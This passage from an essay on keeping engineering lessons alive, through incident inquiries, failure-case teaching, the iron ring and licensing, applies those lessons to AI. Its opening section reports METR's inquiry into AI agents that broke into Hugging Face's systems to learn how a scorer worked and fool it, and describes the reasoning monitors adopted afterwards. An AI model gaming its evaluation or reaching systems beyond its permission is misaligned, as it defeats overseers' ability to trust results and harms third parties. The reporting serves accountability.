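OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much larger set chosen by a simpler rule. METR revised its report substantially each time, so a report based only on the first visit would have been less accurate.

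METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said they were trying to steal the answers. A developer who believed those accounts might have concentrated on hiding the answers, which would have done little good.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in its investigation. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

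OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. METR said that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions. It stood by its findings, but acknowledged that some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing reflected a concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The NTSB doesn't have this concern, because an airline can't refuse an investigation.

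OpenAI made extensive changes afterwards. It already had automatic monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. It now requires them for any training or testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also has clearer rules about who must be told of a warning and who can stop a test, which directly address the failure in May.

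These remedies are specific enough for other companies to copy. But METR's remit did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. After a plane crash, the NTSB writes the recommendations and decides whether the responses to them are adequate. Here OpenAI chose its own remedies, and the inquiry included no plan for an outsider to check a year later whether they were still in force.

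Some facts that other developers could use are still missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive wants a law requiring companies to release such instructions, along with records of what the agents did. According to CyberScoop, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

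## Lessons kept in people through courses and licences

An incident report helps only the engineers who read it, and few people go looking for old failures once they are busy with a project. A course can show the same failures to every student before they start work. A licensing requirement can also keep people from practising until they show they know the basics.

### Teaching with failures

Civil engineering teachers often build lessons around collapses. One common example is the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two suspended walkways fell into a crowded lobby in 1981 and killed 114 people. The designers had planned to hang both walkways, one above the other, from the same long rods. To make assembly easier, the steel contractor switched to two sets of shorter rods and hung the lower walkway from the upper one. The total weight stayed the same, but the connections on the upper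 walkway now carried both walkways, which doubled their load. The structural engineers approved the change without checking those connections.

Delatte and Bagaka's (2014), in *Assessment Results*, quote a teacher who has first-year students calculate the forces before and after the change, and only then tells them what happened. The students learn the reason for the rule and practise the check that the engineers missed.

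The teacher took part in a project that added failure cases to existing courses at twelve universities. Teachers typically spent four or five hours a semester on the cases, and their main complaint was that it was hard to find time without dropping other material. In focus groups, students remembered the cases accurately and could discuss how engineers might have prevented each failure.

There is much less evidence that studying failure cases changes how students later work. Delatte and Bagaka's analysed 718 survey responses from seven universities, but the surveys asked students to rate their own learning. In an earlier study of 279 students, *The Role of Exposure to Failure Case Studies* (Bagaka's, Delatte and Bosela, 2012), students expected the cases to make them more careful and more likely to look for errors. Neither study followed the students into their jobs.

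The earlier study also suggested that failure cases are more useful to students who already have some technical background. Ratings were generally lowest in a first-year seminar and highest in a graduate course, but the graduate course was entirely about building failures. The study found no significant difference between lower-level and upper-level courses on the measures that included case studies.

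Research on ethics teaching gives another reason for caution. In *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, Pappas and Berne cite reviews in which people's skill at moral judgement explained only about 10 to 15% of the variation in their behaviour (a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4). This matters more when engineers are pressed to ignore a lesson than when they don't know it. A student can learn in an hour that the second set of rods doubles the load, but an engineer who knows this still needs the confidence to refuse when a manager wants the drawings signed today.

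Pappas and Berne tried to teach 84 students the confidence to raise objections at work by having them script and rehearse ways of doing so. The students became more confident and did better in test scenarios, but the study did not measure what they did in real jobs.

### The iron ring

Many Canadian engineers wear a plain, rough-edged ring on the little finger of their working hand. They receive it at a ceremony where they promise not to let "Bad Workmanship or Faulty Material" pass in their work. Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer and professor, proposed the idea in 1922, and the writer Rudyard Kipling wrote the words. More than half a million engineers have made the promise since the first ceremony in 1925, according to *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*, published by the Corporation of the Seven Wardens, which runs the ceremony.

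Patients at a veterans' hospital in Toronto made the first iron rings, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Iron Ring*. A popular story holds that the rings came from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge, but EGM Heritage's *Iron Ring Ceremony*, on a history site about engineering in Manitoba, calls this a myth.

The ceremony's custodians trace its origins to the Quebec collapse, but the promise doesn't fit the main cause well, which was an untested design. An engineer could insist on good steel and careful workmanship and still make that mistake. The ring reminds its wearer of a general duty, but engineers have to learn the specific lesson about untested designs elsewhere.

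The iron ring ceremony is voluntary, as Engineers Canada's *100 years of the iron ring* (2025) points out, and the ring is not a qualification. Nobody seems to have tested whether it makes engineers' work safer. A review that began in 2022 found that the ceremony was not fully serving its purpose for many participants, and its custodians introduced a modernised version in 2025.

The closest evidence comes from Dutch banks, whose employees must by law swear an oath that includes putting customers' interests first. In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022), trained auditors posed as customers at 201 branches. They said they were thinking of borrowing €8,000 for a car, although they had €12,000 in savings. A Dutch budgeting institute advised keeping about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer did not need the loan. Even so, 46.3% of the advisers favoured the loan,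 which would earn the bank money. When the customer began by asking what the banker's oath was for, only 29.9% did. Asking how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath, did not have this effect.

A timely reminder of a promise may therefore change what people do. But all the advisers were under the same oath, so the experiment measured the effect of the reminder, not the oath. A customer who asks about the oath may also seem well informed, and earlier research found that customers who seem well informed get better advice. An engineer who has worn a ring for thirty years may hardly notice it. A specific question at the moment of approval, such as whether anyone has tested this method at this size, would probably influence the engineer more.

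### What computing students learn

Teachers have begun to use AI failures in the same way. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes a trial of the database in one 80-minute class of a graduate elective at an American university. Each student looked through ten incidents, picked one, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

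Thirty-six students completed a questionnaire before or after the class, and 30 of them completed both. Two-thirds said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course. The students also chose the value they thought most urgent for the responsible use of AI.

| Most urgent value | Students before | Students after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
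| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

Two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34, so a shift of this size could easily be due to chance. The study had no control group, and two of the researchers helped teach the course, which may have encouraged students to give favourable answers. Students filled in the second questionnaire within three days, so it could not measure whether they remembered the incidents a year later or built anything differently.

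The exercise also taught students what had gone wrong but not how to prevent it. For about half of the incidents they picked, students recorded that nobody had fixed the problem or that the outcome was unclear. Most still thought that machine learning experts had a crucial role in preventing harm, but the database did not give them a better idea of how to prevent it. The Hyatt exercise works better because students learn which calculation would have prevented the collapse.

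Many students can graduate without a course in ordinary software security, even though the field has had clear remedies to teach for decades. Cable (2024), in *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce*, wrote as an adviser at CISA that 23 of the top 24 American universities for computer science did not require one. Cable had posted the underlying list, *Security requirements for computer science degrees*, under the username cablej. Many of its links are to course catalogues from 2016 to 2019, but Cable said in 2024 that the result had not changed.

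Such counts depend on how people read the requirements. The one exception on Cable's list is the University of California, San Diego. An older study by the security company CloudPassage, covered in Dark Reading's *Top US Undergraduate Computer Science Programs Skip Cybersecurity Classes*, also found only one exception among the top 36, but it was the University of Michigan. Both counts still suggest that a compulsory course is rare at the best-known universities.

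A degree can cover security without a separate course. Since 2019, ABET, the main American accreditor of engineering and computing degrees, has required accredited computing programmes to show that they cover security, according to *The State of the Practice Integrating Security* (2025). But ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2022* specify topics and leave the choice of courses to the university, so a few lectures might be enough. Accreditation is also voluntary, and several famous departments don't have it.

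Cable lists three obstacles from a workshop of educators. Universities treat security as a specialist subject, employers do not ask graduates for it, and many lecturers know little about it because they went through the same system. The last is the mentoring problem from the cohort model, since teachers who never learned a lesson can't pass it on. A university can get around this by bringing in an expert, as one did in *Cybersecurity as a Crosscutting Concept Across an Undergrad Computer Science Curriculum* (2023). Students felt the benefit several years later, but neither the lecturers nor the expert had enough incentive to continue without the organisation's support.

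Even a compulsory course would miss many programmers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Computer Science Courses Must Teach Cybersecurity to Meet US Government Goals* cites 2022 research in which 38% of developers had not learned to code at a college or university. The share is probably higher among people who build software by prompting.

Teaching about AI safety is newer and mostly optional. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, had taught several thousand people in online courses by 2025. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had trained several hundred. These programmes matter for a small research field, but they mostly attract people who already care about safety. An engineer who speeds up training runs, or a developer adding a chatbot to a shop's website, may never join one.

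Universities could reach more of these people, but *Do I Have to Take This Class?* reviewed 250 computer science degrees around the world and found that almost half the universities offered no course in computing ethics. Accreditors may soon have more influence over AI degrees. CSAB, which helps develop ABET's computing criteria, has described proposed criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning, and a final decision could come in autumn 2026. If such criteria required students to investigate a real failure and test a remedy, accredited departments would have to keep teaching this even after the lecturer who started it left.

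### What a licence adds

Unlike a course, a licence requirement can stop people who skipped the training from doing the work. To become a licensed professional engineer in the United States, a graduate usually passes an exam in the fundamentals, works under experienced engineers for about four years, and then passes a second exam in one discipline. Only a licensed engineer may approve the plans for a bridge or a large building. That engineer is personally responsible for the design, and can be sued or lose the licence if the design is negligent. After the Hyatt collapse, Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers.

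The examinations make newcomers learn about dangers they would not know of, and the supervised years let them pick up skills that no examination can test. An engineer who signs a bad design could lose their licence and their career, which gives them a reason to resist a manager who wants to ignore a lesson and makes refusing easier to explain. But the Hyatt engineers were licensed when they approved the fatal change, so a licence does not guarantee that anyone does the calculation.

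Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, on the grounds that the company is responsible for its products. So many of the people who design aircraft, cars and medical devices don't need a licence. If AI companies got the same exemption, a licensing law would not cover most of the people who train large models.

Engineers also normally pass their examinations only once. Many states require some continuing education, but attending a seminar doesn't show that an engineer can still do the work. Airline pilots, by contrast, return to a simulator once or twice a year, where an examiner watches them deal with emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. American rules also bar them from carrying passengers unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The simulator checks make pilots practise for rare emergencies,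 because skills they seldom use could fade without anyone noticing.

Repeated testing prepares people for a danger only if the test includes it. Before the 737 MAX crashes, simulator sessions did not prepare pilots for a false activation of MCAS, because Boeing had kept the system out of their manual. AI developers would have the same problem if their yearly exams covered only the previous year's failures.

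### The software engineering examination

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. There was no exam in the subject, so the state accepted long experience instead.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999. It argued that the field had not settled what a software engineer must know and that no set of methods could yet assure the public that software was reliable, so a licence might give false confidence. The usual route to a licence also began with a general engineering exam, which covered subjects few programmers had studied, such as thermodynamics.

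The ACM's argument was strong at the time. SQL injection, for instance, had been public knowledge for only a few months. The argument is weaker now for injection flaws and password storage, which have had standard solutions for many years and would be easy to test in an exam. But it still applies to much of AI. An examiner could ask a candidate to explain prompt injection or reward hacking, but could not ask for a complete solution to either.

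After Texas, other states eventually supported a national examination in software engineering. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards wrote in favour of it. NCEES, the council of American engineering licensing boards, first offered the exam in April 2013.

Only 81 candidates took the software engineering examination over its first five sittings, or about 16 each time, according to NCEES. Another 19 registered for April 2018. The council reviews any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two sittings in a row, and in February 2018 its board accepted a recommendation to drop this one. Florida's licensing board, FBPE, gives the end date as April 2019 in *NCEES ending Software Engineering discipline exam*.

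Other small disciplines attracted more candidates. NSPE (2018), the American society for licensed engineers, reported that in April 2017 the software examination had 15 first-time candidates, while naval architecture and marine engineering had 55 and chemical engineering had 317. Tim Miller, who ran examinations for NCEES, told the society that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards did not regulate the profession. He also suggested few people with software engineering degrees were taking the earlier examination in fundamentals.

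Programmers could get almost any job without the licence, so they had little reason to spend years earning it. The episode shows that a voluntary licence attracts few people unless employers or customers ask for it or the law requires it. The low numbers don't show that licensing would have failed to improve software.

### Whether licensing raises quality

Economists have studied licensing mostly in other occupations, with discouraging results. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the dental health of new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser licensing rules for dentists. Recruits from the stricter states did not have healthier teeth, but dental care cost more there. A 2015 White House review concluded that most research had not found that licensing improved quality or safety, though it noted that quality is hard to measure.

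Midwives are an exception. The economist D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American licensing laws from the early twentieth century and found that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%.

The two results may differ because the dental study compared strict licensing with looser licensing, while the midwifery study compared having a licence with having none. The first basic requirement may do a lot of good even if later additions mostly keep out competitors. Midwives also had something specific to learn, since basic hygiene could prevent many infections. By that reasoning, a short examination on access control and injection flaws could be more useful than a long one on general principles of responsible AI.

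These studies provide little evidence about rare disasters, because researchers need many cases to detect an effect. Licensing bridge engineers could be worthwhile if it prevented a single collapse in thirty years, but an ordinary comparison between states probably wouldn't detect the effect.

### Licences for AI developers and companies

The best-known AI licensing proposals would apply to companies. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the development of the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body.

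A company licence has a clear advantage over disclosure rules such as California's SB 53, because the regulator can refuse permission before anyone is harmed and can insist on a remedy even if managers would rather take the risk. If the regulator keeps good records, it can also preserve a lesson after everyone who learned it has left the company.

Critics object that licensing protects established companies from smaller rivals, because established companies can afford lawyers and long applications. A regulator also needs enough experts to judge what it is approving, and the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own staff to certify the 737 MAX. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with some of the world's best-paying employers. If it did not understand the models, its approval could give the false assurance that worried the ACM.

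A personal licence could be useful for a small number of jobs. For example, the law could require a licensed person to approve the release of each powerful model, and that person could lose the licence for ignoring a known danger. Under such a law, the expert testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update could have taken their concerns to someone with more to lose from a bad launch than from a late one. But a licence holder might block useful products to protect their own career, so the law would need to punish negligence rather than every bad outcome.

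The law already requires an engineer for structures that could hurt many people, and it could similarly require a licence to build software that controls medical equipment or holds the records of millions. Requiring a licence from everyone who builds with AI would make little sense. A shop owner should be able to make a booking site without one, just as a homeowner can put up a shed.

Coding agents make it harder to decide who should hold the licence. Engineers may approve drawings that other people prepared under their supervision, and the same rule could apply to code that an agent writes. But few reviewers could keep up. At half an hour each, the 110 million pull requests that agents drafted on GitHub in September 2026 would take 55 million hours to review, or about a month's work for 340,000 people. Licence holders with that workload would start approving code they had not read, much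 as Uber's operator stopped watching the road, and would be legally responsible for work they could not really control.

Regulators could instead test the agents themselves, just as they certify an aircraft's design separately from its pilots. Repeated checks would be much cheaper for an agent than for a pilot. A security test like the one from Endor Labs costs hundreds of dollars a run, so a developer could repeat it for every new version. Examiners would need to use new, secret tasks and test each agent together with the software around it.

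A licence works partly because its holder fears losing it, and there is no good reason to expect an AI agent to have that fear. People or companies would still have to bear the legal responsibility. For a hospital system, that could be the licensed engineer who approved it and their employer. Responsibility for basic protections on the shop owner's booking site, such as access rules, fits better with the service that wrote and published the site.
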